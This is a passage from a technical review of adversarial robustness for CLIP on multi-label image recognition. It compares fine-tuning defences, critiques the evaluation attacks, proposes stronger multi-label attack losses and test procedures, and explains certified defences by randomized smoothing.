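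The fine-tuning data has little in common with the test data. TinyImageNet, for instance, has no general class for people, although "person" is the most common label in MS-COCO. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) argues that such brief fine-tuning overfits the model to its training images. It found that two models fine-tuned this way had lost about 50 and 45 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, without any attack. Its own model trains on attacked images from the start and uses much more varied data. On MS-COCO, the damage from fine-tuning ranges from slight to severe. When plain CLIP chooses three labels per image without an attack, 45.3% of them are correct, compared with 43.8% for the best hardened model and 33.7% for the worst.

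The strength of the training attack isn't entirely clear. A draft of the paper gives a training budget of 2/255 for the models in the CW-100 test, and the appendix gives 1/255 for those in the second test. I/255 is more plausible for both. When Lu and colleagues trained one of the methods, FARE, at 2/255, its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures dropped to 8%. A model that damaged would be unlikely to score within two points of plain CLIP on MS-COCO, as FARE does. If the training budget was 1/255, the test at 4/255 allowed changes four times as large as any the models had trained on.

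### Five ways to harden CLIP

TeCoA is the oldest of the five. *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* introduced its training loss, which pulls the vector of each attacked image towards the text vector of the correct label and away from those of the other labels. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy on CLIP's logits.

FARE, from *Robust CLIP* (2024), uses no labels. It trains the encoder to give an attacked image nearly the same vector that the original CLIP gave the unaltered one, so the vector should keep the information CLIP encoded about the picture, including objects that a single label leaves out.

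PMG-AFT comes from *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024). In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) describe it as TeCoA with two extra terms that use the original CLIP as a guide.

TGA-ZSR uses attention maps, which mark the parts of an image that match a text. According to *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need*, one part of TGA-ZSR's training makes the model's map for an attacked image resemble the original CLIP's map for the unaltered image. Another part keeps the two models' maps similar on unaltered images, to preserve accuracy on those images.

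UCAT adds a second term to TeCoA's loss. Lu and colleagues had noticed that attacks often make plain CLIP more confident as well as wrong, and they wanted training to correct both. They convert the cosine similarity between the image and each label k into an amount of "evidence":

αₖ = exp( (cosₖ + 1) / τ′ ), with τ′ = 0.07

These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of label probabilities. The ratios between the α values show which labels the model prefers, and their total shows how much evidence it has overall. The training loss is then

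L = cross-entropy on the attacked image + λ · KL( Dir(α attacked) ‖ Dir(α unaltered) )

where KL measures how far the first distribution is from the second, and λ sets the weight of that term.

If two labels have cosines of 0.28 and 0.25, their evidence is about 87 million and 57 million, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. CLIP's own softmax, at its sharpest setting, makes the odds 20 to 1. If an attack lowers both cosines by 0.05, the softmax probabilities don't change, but the evidence for each label falls by half, and the KL term penalises the drop.

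### The scores under CW-100

The table gives F1@3 and mAP in per cent, without an attack and under CW-100 at 1/255.

| Model | F1@3, no attack | F1@3, CW-100 | mAP, no attack | mAP, CW-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 45.90 | 25.52 | 51.96 | 17.72 |
| TeCoA | 34.14 | 30.60 | 46.34 | 37.32 |
| FARE | 44.37 | 33.86 | 49.21 | 29.18 |
| PMG-AFT | 42.29 | 32.72 | 48.94 | 29.75 |
| TGA-ZSR | 37.65 | 33.36 | 48.61 | 38.23 |
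| UCAT | 42.07 | 37.04 | 47.14 | 37.60 |

Every list here has three labels, so precision and recall rise and fall with F1@3, and F1@3 can stand for all three measures. Under attack, UCAT's lists contain an average of 1.10 correct labels per image, and those of FARE, the runner-up, contain 1.00. UCAT and FARE also rank first and second for lists of five, with F1-scores of 35.67% and 32.84%.

Plain CLIP's mAP falls to 17.72% at 1/255, 6.67% at 2/255 and 3.77% at 4/255. The last figure is about what a random ranking would get. The average MS-COCO image has 2.9 of the 80 labels, so a label applies to about 3.7% of the images on average, and a random ranking's average precision is close to that share.

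At 1/255, TGA-ZSR's mAP is only 0.63 points higher than UCAT's. The tables don't show how much results vary across repeated training runs, so the two are best treated as tied. The difference is clearer at 4/255, where TeCoA keeps an mAP of 17.63% and UCAT keeps 14.61%.

TeCoA is therefore the worst hardened model by F1@3 at 1/255 and the best by mAP at 4/255. Even without an attack, it is almost twelve points behind plain CLIP on F1@3 but less than six behind on mAP. One possible cause is a bias towards certain labels. Suppose fine-tuning made a model score "pizza" a little too high on every picture. "Pizza" would then take a place in many top-3 lists and push out correct labels, but mAP wouldn't change because every picture would have received the same bonus. Scores for individual labels would show whether this had happened, but the tables contain only totals.

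### Does calibration explain UCAT's lead?

Lu and colleagues argue that TeCoA and similar methods tie an attacked image too closely to a single label. FARE and UCAT preserve more of the original CLIP's representation of the image, which should help when several labels are correct. UCAT also keeps the model's confidence calibrated.

The first half of this fits the F1@3 column, where UCAT and FARE have the two highest scores under attack. But FARE loses 10.5 points to the attack, more than any other hardened model, and comes second mainly because it starts so high. TeCoA loses only 3.5 points but starts much lower. TeCoA keeps 90% of its original score, TGA-ZSR 89%, UCAT 88%, PMG-AFT 77% and FARE 76%. Preserving CLIP's features seems to protect the starting score but do little to reduce the loss under attack. UCAT does well because its starting score is close to FARE's and its loss is close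 to TeCoA's.

There is less support for the second half, about confidence. The relevant experiments, in which Lu and colleagues removed or changed parts of the UCAT loss, used only single-label datasets. Averaged over 16 of these, the results in per cent were:

| Training loss | No attack | CW-100 at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone (TeCoA's loss) | 43.83 | 29.25 |
| With a term that matches softmax probabilities | 45.05 | 29.28 |
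| With UCAT's term | 54.17 | 31.41 |
| With UCAT's term, KL reversed | 36.72 | 24.66 |

UCAT's term adds ten points of accuracy without an attack but only two under attack. The paper attributes UCAT's advantage over softmax matching to the total amount of evidence, which softmax discards. But the two methods can also differ in how sharply they separate the labels, and the results depend heavily on τ′. With τ′ at 0.03 instead of 0.07, the UCAT loss still includes the total evidence, but the model scored only 44.01% without an attack and 28.50% under AutoAttack. Cross-entropy alone did about as well, at 43.83% and 28.74%. Most of the gain appeared between τ′ values of 0.05 and 0.07.

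A larger τ′ makes the comparison between labels softer. With a smaller τ′ of 0.03, cosines of 0.28 and 0.25 give odds of 2.7 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1, and labels further down the list count for even less. A softer comparison makes the model preserve its second and third choices as well as its first. On a picture of a person and a dog, the second choice may well be correct, so this could explain UCAT's top-3 lead even if confidence plays no role. Nobody has tested this by training UCAT with different values of τ′ and evaluating it on MS-COCO.

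The mAP results also fit the confidence account poorly. An attack that lowers all of an image's logits together can reduce mAP but not the top-3 scores. So if the mAP was calculated from logits, a model that keeps its total evidence steady should gain more on mAP than on F1@3, but UCAT's clear lead is on F1@3.

Lu and colleagues consider the top-k scores more faithful because low-probability noise from irrelevant categories easily affects mAP. They seem to overstate this effect, since average precision depends mostly on the top of the ranking, where the scores are high. Suppose 100 of 5,000 images contain a boat, and noise moves one of them from rank 2,000 to rank 4,000 for "boat". The precision at its position is at most 5% before the move and at most 2.5% after it. Averaged over the 100 boat images, the move alone lowers the average precision for "boat" by about 0.025 percentage points.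 A better reason to prefer F1@3 is that someone using the model to tag photographs would see the top-3 list. Someone searching a collection for boats would care about the ranking that mAP measures, and would have reason to choose TeCoA or TGA-ZSR.

### A joint attack that did less damage

The appendix adds a 100-step PGD attack that maximises binary cross-entropy over an image's labels together. Lu and colleagues present it as a stronger multi-label test. For plain CLIP, the mAP in per cent under the two attacks was:

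| Budget | CW-100 | Joint PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 17.72 | 40.21 |
| 2/255 | 6.67 | 24.94 |
| 4/255 | 3.77 | 11.30 |

Every model that faced both attacks kept a higher mAP under the joint attack with two grey levels than under CW-100 with one. At 1/255, plain CLIP had the best F1@3 of all the models under the joint attack, 40.93% compared with 40.60% for UCAT, but CW-100 cut plain CLIP to 25.52% within the same budget. The joint attack's F1@3 scores alone are therefore weak evidence that hardening CLIP was pointless.

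A likely reason is that CLIP's logits can be far above 0, the threshold between absent and present in binary cross-entropy. Lu and colleagues mention that CLIP's temperature can fall to 0.01. At that temperature, a cosine similarity of 0.25 becomes a logit of 25, so almost every label counts as present with near certainty, whether or not the object is in the picture.

An image might have three correct labels, all with logits of about 25. The attack should lower these, but the sigmoid is so flat there that each gets a weight of about 10⁻¹¹, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The other 77 labels are absent, so their high scores add to the loss, and the attack raises them further, each with a weight of almost exactly 1. It therefore raises the wrong labels without lowering the correct ones or focusing on the gap between any particular pair of correct and wrong labels.

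That is a poor way to change a top-3 list. The text vectors for the labels are similar, since each comes from a prompt like "A photo of a dog." A change that brings the image closer to 77 of them will often bring it closer to the other three too. If all the logits rise by 2, the list stays the same. The margin loss avoids this problem because it depends only on the difference between logits.

Using the cosines without the temperature would restore the gradient, but the wrong labels would still far outweigh the correct ones. A correct label with a cosine of 0.25 would get a weight of 0.44 and a wrong one with a cosine of 0.20 would get 0.55, so the three correct labels together would still have only 3% of the total weight. The paper doesn't give the scaling, so the exact cause is a guess. A loss that covered only the correct labels, at the usual temperature, would have almost no gradient,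 which is hard to reconcile with the fall in plain CLIP's mAP to 11.30% at 4/255.

### Scores that rise under attack

Some of the joint attack's results look impossible for a competent attack, which should never do worse than leaving the image alone. TeCoA's P@3 is 33.73% without an attack and 39.14% with one, so the attack seems to have helped it find more correct labels. When the attack's budget doubles, TeCoA's mAP rises, as mentioned earlier, and TGA-ZSR's P@3 rises from 32.33% to 33.52%.

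A weak attack could produce such reversals, but a simpler explanation may be that four rows of results at 1/255 are in the wrong order. The row printed for TeCoA would belong to FARE, the one for FARE to PMG-AFT, the one for PMG-AFT to TGA-ZSR, and the one for TGA-ZSR to TeCoA. Each cell below gives mAP and then P@3.

| Model | No attack | 1/255, as printed | 1/255, rearranged | 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
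| TeCoA | 46.3 / 33.7 | 38.9 / 39.1 | 44.6 / 32.3 | 42.1 / 30.5 |
| FARE | 49.2 / 43.8 | 43.3 / 38.6 | 38.9 / 39.1 | 23.8 / 32.9 |
| PMG-AFT | 48.9 / 41.8 | 46.4 / 36.0 | 43.3 / 38.6 | 34.6 / 32.9 |
| TGA-ZSR | 48.6 / 37.2 | 44.6 / 32.3 | 46.4 / 36.0 | 42.8 / 33.5 |

After the rearrangement, every score falls as the budget grows, and all three oddities disappear. The rearrangement also removes the one case in which the joint attack beat CW-100, the printed P@3 of TGA-ZSR (32.33% compared with 32.95%). The table can't prove that there was a mix-up. The paper's harmonic means, which combine each model's F1@3 with and without the attack, match the rows as printed, so any mix-up must have happened before they were calculated.

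If the rows are out of order, the rise in TeCoA's mAP results from a clerical error and isn't evidence about the attack. The figures for plain CLIP are enough to make the case against the joint attack even without that rise. These oddities don't weaken the CW-100 results, because CW-100 was a separate run with a different loss.

The joint attack agrees with CW-100 on some of the rankings. UCAT has the best F1@3 at 2/255 (37.94%) and 4/255 (30.32%), and TeCoA has the best mAP at 4/255 (31.29%, compared with 28.01% for UCAT). Because the two attacks use different losses, their agreement is some evidence that these rankings aren't specific to one attack, although both attacks could share a weakness, such as a coarse step size.

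### Which labels did CW-100 attack?

The paper does not make clear whether CW-100, its main test, attacked several labels at once or one at a time. The discussion of the MS-COCO results describes CW as an attack that disturbs several labels at once. However, the appendix introduces the joint attack as an alternative to attacking "a single label at a time", which suggests that CW-100 attacked labels individually. The paper gives no multi-label CW formula that could settle the question.

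Either version could easily arise from the code that Xing and colleagues released for single-label tests. The code marks the correct label with a 1 and every other label with a 0, multiplies each label's logit by its mark, and adds up the results to get the correct label's logit. It then subtracts the highest logit among the labels marked 0. Suppose a picture shows a person and a dog, and CLIP gives logits of 28 for "person", 26 for "dog", 24 for "car" and 22 for "boat".

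If the tester marks only "person", the loss depends on 28 − 26 = 2, and the attack lowers "person" while raising "dog", which is also correct. If the tester marks both correct labels, the same code calculates 28 + 26 − 24 = 30, and the attack lowers "person" and "dog" together while raising "car". Marking both would thus turn the single-label attack into a multi-label one without a new formula. Lu and colleagues may or may not have used this code.

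The scores are mixed evidence on whether the attack worked against every correct label in an image. Under CW-100 at 1/255, the number of correct labels in plain CLIP's top three falls from 1.36 to 0.76 per image, a loss of 0.60. An attack that removed one label per image could cause that loss. An attack on every correct label might be expected to leave fewer, since the same budget cut plain CLIP's average accuracy on single-label datasets from 64% to 4%. However, pushing a label out of the top three is harder than pushing it out of first place. By 4/255, the mAP is also down to chance level, which would be surprising if the attack had been strengthening correct labels.

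UCAT, one of the hardened models, loses only 0.15 correct labels per image at 1/255. That is a good result if the attack targeted every correct label. But if it targeted only one and sometimes raised another's score, much of the apparent robustness could come from the attack's choice of target. Attacking each label separately also produces several altered copies of the same picture, so the test needs a rule for combining them into one score.

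Anyone repeating the test would need to get the loss and the missing values of the step size and κ from the code repository that Lu and colleagues name.

### Captions instead of labels

Multi-label tests of robust CLIP models are rare. Most papers on these models report averages over single-label datasets, and those that use MS-COCO often use its captions instead of its labels. For example, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests different image encoders in LLaVA, a model that describes pictures and answers questions about them. With plain CLIP as the encoder, an attack at 4/255 cut the caption score on MS-COCO from 121.3 to 12.9. With Sim-CLIP, a hardened encoder, the score started lower, at 106.8, but fell only to 60.7.

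As in the label tests, hardening reduces quality somewhat on ordinary pictures but prevents a much larger loss under attack. But a caption scores higher when its wording resembles what human annotators wrote. It can leave out a bicycle at the edge of the picture and still score well, and rephrasing it can lower the score even if it still mentions every object. Caption scores therefore can't show whether UCAT or TeCoA is better at keeping a particular label.

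## How could a stronger multi-label test be built?

For single-label classifiers, AutoAttack avoids many of CW-100's weaknesses. It runs four attacks, adjusts its own step sizes, and counts a success if any of the four fools the model. Multi-label recognisers seem to have no equivalent. *MLA-CoE* (November 2026) reviews around twenty multi-label attacks but no standard set. Much of AutoAttack would work for multi-label recognisers with new loss functions, and a thorough test would take less computation than the number of label combinations suggests.

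### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss. Their ensemble consists of:

- APGD-CE, a version of PGD that sets its own step size and maximises cross-entropy.
- APGD-DLR, the same search with a new loss, run once towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels.
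- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, again with nine targets.
- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random positions. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed it to work from the model's scores alone, so gradient masking doesn't affect it.

Each gradient-based run takes 100 steps, the same as CW-100, and Square Attack gets 5,000 queries.

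APGD starts with a step of 2ε, enough to cross a pixel's whole allowed range. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. After each halving, it returns to the best image so far. With ε at 1/255, two halvings bring the step down from two grey levels to half a level, small enough to settle on a peak that a fixed step of one level would keep jumping over.

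On average, the choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Over 43 models, accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner margin loss was 50.4% with the best fixed setting of PGD and 49.5% with APGD. Accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy was 54.0%. APGD was weaker than the best version of PGD on a few models, mostly ones with masked gradients, where a constant step of 2ε worked best. An extra run with a coarse step is therefore worth keeping.

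The new loss is the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

The numerator of the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is the Carlini-Wagner margin. DLR divides this margin by another gap between logits, so multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the loss. On individual models, accuracy after an attack with the plain margin was up to 21 percentage points higher than after an attack with DLR, and never more than 5 points lower.

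Four of the defences that Croce and Hein tested show why one attack isn't enough. The table gives the accuracy left, in per cent.

| Dataset | Originally reported | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | Worst result per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.6 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
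| MNIST | 94.61 | 94.05 | 93.56 | 94.74 | 88.00 | 87.99 |

FAB had no effect on the third defence, which scores 79.28% without an attack. Square Attack lowered that defence's score more than any gradient-based attack did. In the second row, the combined attacks produce a score almost two points lower than the best single attack does, because they succeeded on different images.

### Where AutoAttack assumes one correct label

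In the earlier picture of a person and a dog, the logits are 3 for "person", 2.5 for "dog", −1 for "car" and −2 for "boat". If the tester enters "person" as the correct label, DLR is −0.5/4 = −0.125. It becomes positive once the logit for "dog" exceeds the logit for "person", which is the same false success that the Carlini-Wagner margin allows. If the three highest labels are all correct, the formula uses no wrong label's logit.

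The targeted version of DLR replaces the highest other logit with that of a chosen target t:

−(z_y − z_t) / (highest logit − average of the third- and fourth-highest logits)

AutoAttack picks the nine highest-scoring labels other than y as targets, so its first target here would be "dog". FAB has the same problem, because it estimates the boundary between y and t. The fix is simple under a threshold rule, because each label has its own boundary at a logit of 0. Under a top-k rule, the relevant boundaries lie between pairs of correct and wrong labels.

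Square Attack is the easiest to adapt because it only needs a number that falls as the attack makes progress. That number could be the image's F1@3, but a margin would guide the search better. F1@3 changes only when a correct label enters or leaves the top three, so most random patches would leave it unchanged. APGD-CE could switch to binary cross-entropy, but on CLIP that loss may saturate, as it probably did in the joint attack by Lu and colleagues.

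### A margin for several labels

One possible replacement for DLR compares the lowest correct logit with the highest wrong one. For an image with T correct labels, it would be

−(lowest correct logit − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − (T+2)th-highest logit)

With one correct label, this is the original DLR. In the example it is −3.5/5 = −0.7, and it becomes positive when any wrong label outranks a correct one. Like DLR, it would not depend on CLIP's temperature. It would still need testing against the plain margin, because the denominator may work well for one correct label but not for five.

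The comparison also has to account for the length of the list. With two correct labels and a top-3 rule, one wrong label is on the list from the start. To remove "dog", the attack has to push it below both "car" and "boat", so it has to close the gap between "dog" and the fourth-highest logit. *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning* (2022) includes a training loss based on this gap, defined as the difference between the lowest correct score and the (k+1)th-highest score overall. Training widens the gap up to a set margin. An attacker can remove that limit and reduce the gap instead.

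Even after "dog" has left the list, it is still the correct label with the lowest score, so the attack would keep lowering that score instead of the score for "person". The loss should therefore skip correct labels that are already off the list.

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, faced a similar problem with models that label every pixel. Cross-entropy gives the most weight to pixels that are already wrong, so they masked those pixels out. On an undefended PASCAL VOC model, with a budget of half a grey level and 300 steps, two earlier attacks left 46.9% and 43.0% of the pixels correct. The masked loss left 33.2%, and an ensemble of three new attacks left 31.1%. A masked label can become correct again once the attack stops targeting it, so the attack should also save the most damaging image it has produced.

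Even a good margin shouldn't be the only loss. In single-label tests, *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found the margin the most reliable loss on average but weaker than cross-entropy on some models. Combining cross-entropy with the margin or DLR in the same PGD run lowered accuracy by about another point. A multi-label test could similarly combine the masked margin with a hinge for each label in one run.

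### Separate targets or more restarts?

A margin attack can use all its steps on a wrong label that can't win within the perturbation budget. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a single input value. Lowering the value lets one wrong label win, while raising it brings another wrong label closer but not close enough within the budget. A margin attack from a random start raises the value half the time, so two starts find the mistake 75% of the time. Two runs, each aimed at a different wrong label, always find it.

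Gowal and colleagues' attack, MultiTargeted, makes a separate run for each wrong label and counts any resulting mistake as a success. They prove that it finds the best possible attack on a linear classifier. This guarantee does not hold for deep networks, and the paper includes artificial cases in which ordinary PGD does better.

The gain on a real network can be large. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) reports a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 61.10% with untargeted PGD and 56.30% with MultiTargeted. The comparison was uneven because MultiTargeted repeated its 20 restarts of 200 steps for each of the nine wrong labels, which took 36,000 steps per image, while untargeted PGD ran them once, which took 4,000. The extra computation probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because untargeted PGD with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps, or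 100,000 steps in all, was a slightly weaker attack than the 4,000-step version.

Other results favour restarts. Gowal and colleagues reduced an MNIST network's accuracy to 88.21% with carefully tuned ordinary PGD, slightly below the 88.36% they reached with MultiTargeted. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used a greedy algorithm to divide a fixed number of network passes among several minimum-norm attacks, based on how much each improved the results on 17 models. Under the L∞ norm, the algorithm gave 8,700 of the 12,000 passes to random restarts and only 100 to targeted runs. Under L2, it gave 4,000 to restarts and 4,700 to targeted runs.

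All of this evidence comes from single-label classifiers. Separate runs have another use when an image has several correct labels, because removing "person" and removing "dog" are different errors. It makes sense to run the attack separately for each correct label, then use any remaining computation for restarts instead of trying every possible wrong label.

### Keeping the worst result

After several attacks, the tester has several altered copies of each image and must choose one. For exact match, the tester can choose any copy that the model labels incorrectly. For top-k scores with pooled counts, the worst case is the copy with the fewest correct labels among its top k. The tester can make this choice separately for each image.

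This doesn't work for mAP, which ranks all the images together. Suppose image 1 shows a person and a dog, and image 2 shows neither. Two attacks have produced two copies of each image, and the table gives the mAP over both labels for every combination of copies.

| | Image 2, copy C (person 1, dog −1) | Image 2, copy D (person −1, dog 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1, copy A (person 0, dog 2) | 75% | 100% |
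| Image 1, copy B (person 2, dog 0) | 100% | 75% |

Copy A of image 1 lowers mAP only together with copy C, and copy B only together with copy D, so neither copy of image 1 is worse by itself. With four copies of each of 5,000 images, there are 4⁵⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a number with more than 3,000 digits. A tester can start from the single attack with the lowest mAP and swap one image at a time, keeping each swap that lowers mAP, but this may not find the worst combination.

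The worst choice of copies is easy to find for a single label. The average precision for "person" is lowest when every image with a person uses the copy with the lowest "person" score and every other image uses the copy with the highest. Doing this separately for each label and averaging the results gives 50% in the example. No single set of copies reaches 50%, because "person" and "dog" need different copies, but swapping cannot push the average any lower.

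In segmentation, mean intersection over union (mIoU) is also calculated over the whole test set. Croce and colleagues replaced it with an upper bound calculated image by image, in which pixels of rare classes count for more. On a robust PASCAL VOC model with a budget of 12 grey levels, weighting the loss this way lowered mIoU to 6.7%, compared with 10.3% without the weighting, although it left more pixels correct (36.9% compared with 31.5%). An attack on mAP could likewise give more weight to rare labels. If 100 images contain a boat and 2,000 contain a person, hiding one boat can lower its label's average precision about twenty times as much as hiding one person.

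### What a full test would cost

Running one 100-step attack on each of 80 labels in 5,000 images takes 5,000 × 80 × 100 = 40 million gradient computations. That is 80 times as many as a single CW-100 run, but at 1,000 computations per second it would finish in about eleven hours. Attacking every possible set of labels is infeasible, because 80 labels form 2⁸⁰ − 1 non-empty sets, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴.

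Most scores can be tested without attacking all those sets. Under a threshold rule, one wrong label spoils an exact match, so 80 separate attacks would find every failure if each were perfect. For F1@3, only the loss of correct labels matters. An image with three correct labels has seven sets to remove, and attacking all seven on 5,000 such images would take 3.5 million gradient computations. An image with ten correct labels has 1,023 sets, so the tester would need to choose labels greedily or use the masked margin.

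Some tests can stop attacking an image early without affecting the result. An exact-match test can drop an image after the model's first mistake on it, and an F1@3 test can drop it once none of the top three labels is correct. An mAP test can't stop early, because a score that falls further can still change the ranking.

Testing on fewer images makes the result less precise but doesn't weaken the attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images. With a random sample of 1,000 images, the standard error of an accuracy is at most 1.6 percentage points. Small samples work less well for mAP, because a label that appears in 0.2% of images would have only about two examples.

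Targeting only a few likely wrong labels is riskier but often works. On ImageNet, Croce and Hein tried only nine of the 999 wrong labels and lowered one model's accuracy to 27.7%, compared with 32.0% for an untargeted attack with five restarts. Ranking the wrong labels by estimated distance, as GASE does, should give a better shortlist than ranking them by score.

Cutting steps or restarts is the worst way to save computation, because it makes models look more robust than they are and exaggerates the robustness of some more than others. Gowal and colleagues suggest tuning the loss and step size with a single start, then using as many restarts as the available computation allows.

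Testing at several budgets requires extra runs, but results from a single budget can be misleading. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L∞ budget, all ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the AutoAttack ranking. Minimum-norm attacks avoid the extra runs. Over the whole range of L∞ budgets, Scionis and colleagues' ensemble of these attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 new models, using 12,000 passes.

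### Attacks built for one defence

A fixed set of attacks can still fail against a defence that changes how the model calculates its scores. For instance, if a recogniser rounds its scores to the nearest 0.1, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker should use the unrounded scores. If a recogniser rejects label lists that break logical rules, as the defence by Melacci and colleagues does, the attack has to produce a list that satisfies those rules.

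Testing defences that use random noise requires a different change. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step, a technique they credit to Athalye and colleagues (2018), and judged success over five runs of the model. Under these attacks, one randomised defence had an accuracy of only 26.3%, compared with a reported 52.8%. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that noise can reverse its effect. ML-CW with no safety margin would have the same weakness.

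*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes a classifier that compares each image with a typical example of each class and partly recalculates those examples from its predictions for the current batch. A tiny change to an image can switch a prediction and abruptly shift the examples, which defeats ordinary gradient attacks. Wang therefore tests the defence by running AutoAttack on several substitute models, including the original classifier without the new component.

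Defences for CLIP now combine both difficulties. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that adjusts the text prompts to each image and averages the scores over 32 randomly altered views. Its accuracy on ImageNet at a perturbation size of 1/255 is 58.42%, compared with 1.15% for plain CLIP. The attack covers the complete defence, as it should, but the main results use only 10 steps of PGD. Averaging 20 gradients, each taken over 32 views, would require 640 computations per step, so a single 100-step run on 5,000 images would require 320 million.

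Attacks of this kind also take expert work, some of which language models may come to do. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published defences without help. The better of two systems broke 21% of them in March 2025, and models have become much more capable since then.

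## Can multi-label robustness be proved instead of tested?

Multi-label robustness can be partly proved. *MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) proves that a recogniser keeps some of its correct labels under any small change to the image. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) proves the same when an attacker can repaint one small patch in any way. Both methods alter the recogniser to make the proof possible, and the scores they guarantee are much lower than the scores without an attack.

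An attack gives an upper bound on the worst-case score, and a certificate gives a lower bound. Saxena and Verma (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, report both figures for a traffic-sign classifier with a defence against adversarial stickers. The classifier got 85.7% of signs right under attack, and the certificate guaranteed 60.0%. If both figures cover the same images, accuracy against the best possible sticker lies somewhere between them. Before mask-aware training, the figures were 74.6% and 4.8%. A gap that wide means the attack missed many mistakes or the proof is far too cautious, but the two figures aren't enough to tell which.

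### Smoothing a recogniser with noise

MultiGuard relies on randomised smoothing, which replaces a network's answer on an image with its most common answer on noisy copies of that image. The most common answer is harder to change with a tiny alteration to the image than a single answer is, because two nearly identical images produce nearly the same collection of noisy copies.

For a single-label classifier, suppose the network gives its most common label with probability p, above one half, when the noise on each pixel value has standard deviation σ. No change with an L2 length below

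R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can then alter the smoothed answer, a result that *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) credits to Cohen and colleagues (2019). Φ(a) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With a σ of 0.5 and a p of 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The formula describes the worst case, in which the network answers "dog" only on the noisy copies that lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the attacker moves the image directly away from that side. After a move of length R, the probability of "dog" is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ). The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a theorem in statistics, shows that no other arrangement with the same starting probability p can make the probability fall further.

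MultiGuard applies the idea to lists of labels:

1. Make 1,000 copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise to each.
2. Run the original recogniser on every copy and take its k′ highest-scoring labels.
3. Count how often each label appears.
4. Return the k labels with the highest counts.

The certificate depends on probabilities that the counts only estimate, so Jia and colleagues use a conservative lower bound for each correct label and a conservative upper bound for each wrong one. All the bounds for an image hold together with 99.9% confidence, which leaves a small chance that an unlucky sample makes the proof wrong. Using these bounds also limits the radius. On a task with 20 labels, a label that appears in all 1,000 copies gets a lower bound of about 99.0%. With a σ of 0.5, the single-label formula then can't certify a radius above about 1.17, however reliable the network is.

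Stronger noise extends the radius but hides more of the image. Jia and colleagues found that a larger σ lowered the scores when there was no attack but made them fall more slowly as R grew. Training the original recogniser on noisy images helped substantially.

### How many correct labels must remain

Suppose an image has d correct labels. If fewer than e of them are among the k predicted labels, then at least k − e + 1 of the predicted labels must be wrong. The certificate rules this out by comparing the lowest possible probabilities of the correct labels after an attack with the highest possible probabilities of the wrong ones.

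Let p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … be the lower bounds for the correct labels, q₁ ≥ q₂ ≥ … the upper bounds for the wrong ones, and s = k − e + 1. The theorem guarantees at least e correct labels for every change of L2 length up to R if low(e) > high(s). Here low(e) is the largest of these values:

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pₑ) − R/σ )

(k′/u) · Φ( Φ⁻¹( (pₑ + … + pₑ₊ᵤ₋₁) / k′ ) − R/σ ), for u from 1 to d − e + 1

and high(s) is the smallest of these:

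Φ( Φ⁻¹(qₛ) + R/σ )

(k′/v) · Φ( Φ⁻¹( (qₛ₋ᵥ₊₁ + … + qₛ) / k′ ) + R/σ ), for v from 1 to s

The first line of each pair treats a single label, and the second treats a group of labels together. The group version works because each noisy copy produces only k′ labels, so the fraction of them that belong to the group always lies between 0 and 1. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that smoothing can certify the average of any bounded quantity.

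A small example shows how much the groups matter. Suppose an image contains a person and a dog, k′ is 1, k is 2, and the attacker's limit R equals σ.

| Labels | Probability before the attack | Limit after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| "person" | 45% | at least 13% |
| "dog" | 45% | at least 13% |
| "person" or "dog" | 90% | at least 61% |
| "boat" | 4% | at most 23% |
| "car" or "boat" | 10% | at most 39% |

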